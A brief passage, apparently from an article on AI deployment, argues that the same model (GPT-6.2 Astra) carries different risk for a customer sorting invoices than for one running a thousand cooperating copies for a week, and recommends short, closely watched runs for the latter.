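The same model can belong in the first row for one customer and the last for another. A company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra to sort invoices is like an airline flying a new aircraft type on an old route, and it can learn a lot from how earlier models did the job. Their record on invoices is of little use to a company that lets a thousand copies work together for a week. That company should start with short, closely watched runs.
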